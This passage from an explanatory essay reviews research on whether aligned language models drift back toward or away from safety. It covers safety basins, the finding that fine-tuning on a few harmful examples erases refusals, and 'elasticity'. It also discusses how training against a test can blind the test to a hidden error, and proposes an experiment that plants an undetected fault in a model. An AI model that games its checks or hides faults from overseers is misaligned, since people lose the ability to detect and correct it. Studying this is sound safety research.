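Even a poor sensor would help. If the tests read $a + 0.1b$ and developers notice any reading above 0.01, they would detect the hidden error in round 25, leaving 24 rounds to act. But training that lowers the reading might reduce either $b$ or the factor 0.1, and in the second case the sensor would no longer respond to $b$. Both would look like success, which is Gillen's worry about training against a test.

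### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on language models concern a different state, the weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open-weight chat models in random directions, by up to half the size of each layer's weights. At each point they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse. Small moves made no difference to this count. Beyond a certain distance, safety dropped almost in a single step, whereas the models' general abilities declined gradually. The researchers named the flat region around the original weights a "safety basin".

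The experiment shows robustness but not attraction, because no process was running that could have brought the altered weights back.

Random changes are also a mild test. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step typically has only about 0.001% of its length along any particular direction, so it barely moves the model the way harmful training would. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on just 10 harmful examples, its failure rate on a larger set of 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85%. With 100 harmful examples the rate reached 95%, but mixing 100 safe examples in with them kept it near its original level. *AsFT* (2025) found that the region is wide along the line between the unaligned and the aligned model and narrow in harmful directions perpendicular to that line.

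The region depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues summarise the region with a score called VISAGE, the average margin of safety over the random changes, which has a maximum of 100. Removing the system prompt cut one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21, even though the weights at the centre were the same.

Further training does provide an update rule, and there is some evidence that it pulls models away from alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models that had received more good examples started out better, deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pre-alignment behaviour. They call the tendency to return to that behaviour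 *elasticity*. It was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data. When new data arrive, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. They compare this to springs of different stiffness. But a spring returns when the force on it stops, whereas their models moved back while the researchers were training them on bad examples. A clean test of attraction would use new data that favour neither the old behaviour nor the new.

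A second experiment comes a little closer to supporting the claim. Ji and colleagues saved successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one always gave a lower loss than the reverse. For one Llama 2 model the losses were 0.167 and 0.235, though in other comparisons they were almost equal. Returning to an earlier version's behaviour was easier than moving to a later one's, but it still required training.

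Many defences try to keep fine-tuning within the safe region by keeping its updates at right angles to the directions in weight space that matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this separation is unstable, because the curvature of the new task's loss gradually bends the path towards those directions. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. This is roughly because a steady acceleration produces a displacement proportional to $t^2$, and the harm is proportional to the square of the displacement. Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16. As with the hidden error in the toy model, a check at the start would find almost nothing wrong, although the growth here is polynomial, not exponential. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity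 to single training examples, to help choose data that do less damage.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a procedure that restores a model's safety after fine-tuning. The restored Qwen model had a higher VISAGE score than models treated with two rival methods. Because the restoring force came from the researchers' procedure, this result is evidence for one of Millidge's actuators. Neither this experiment nor the others show that a displaced model returns to aligned behaviour by itself.

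They also do not test the mechanism that Christiano and Harms describe, in which the model helps with its own correction. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially nobody had tried training a model with corrigibility as its only goal. An experiment could start by planting in a model a small fault that the standard tests miss. The model would then help choose the training data for its successor over many rounds, while in a control group people would choose the data without its help. Researchers who knew about the fault could measure whether it shrank or grew, which would show whether the factor is below or above 1 for at least one hidden error.
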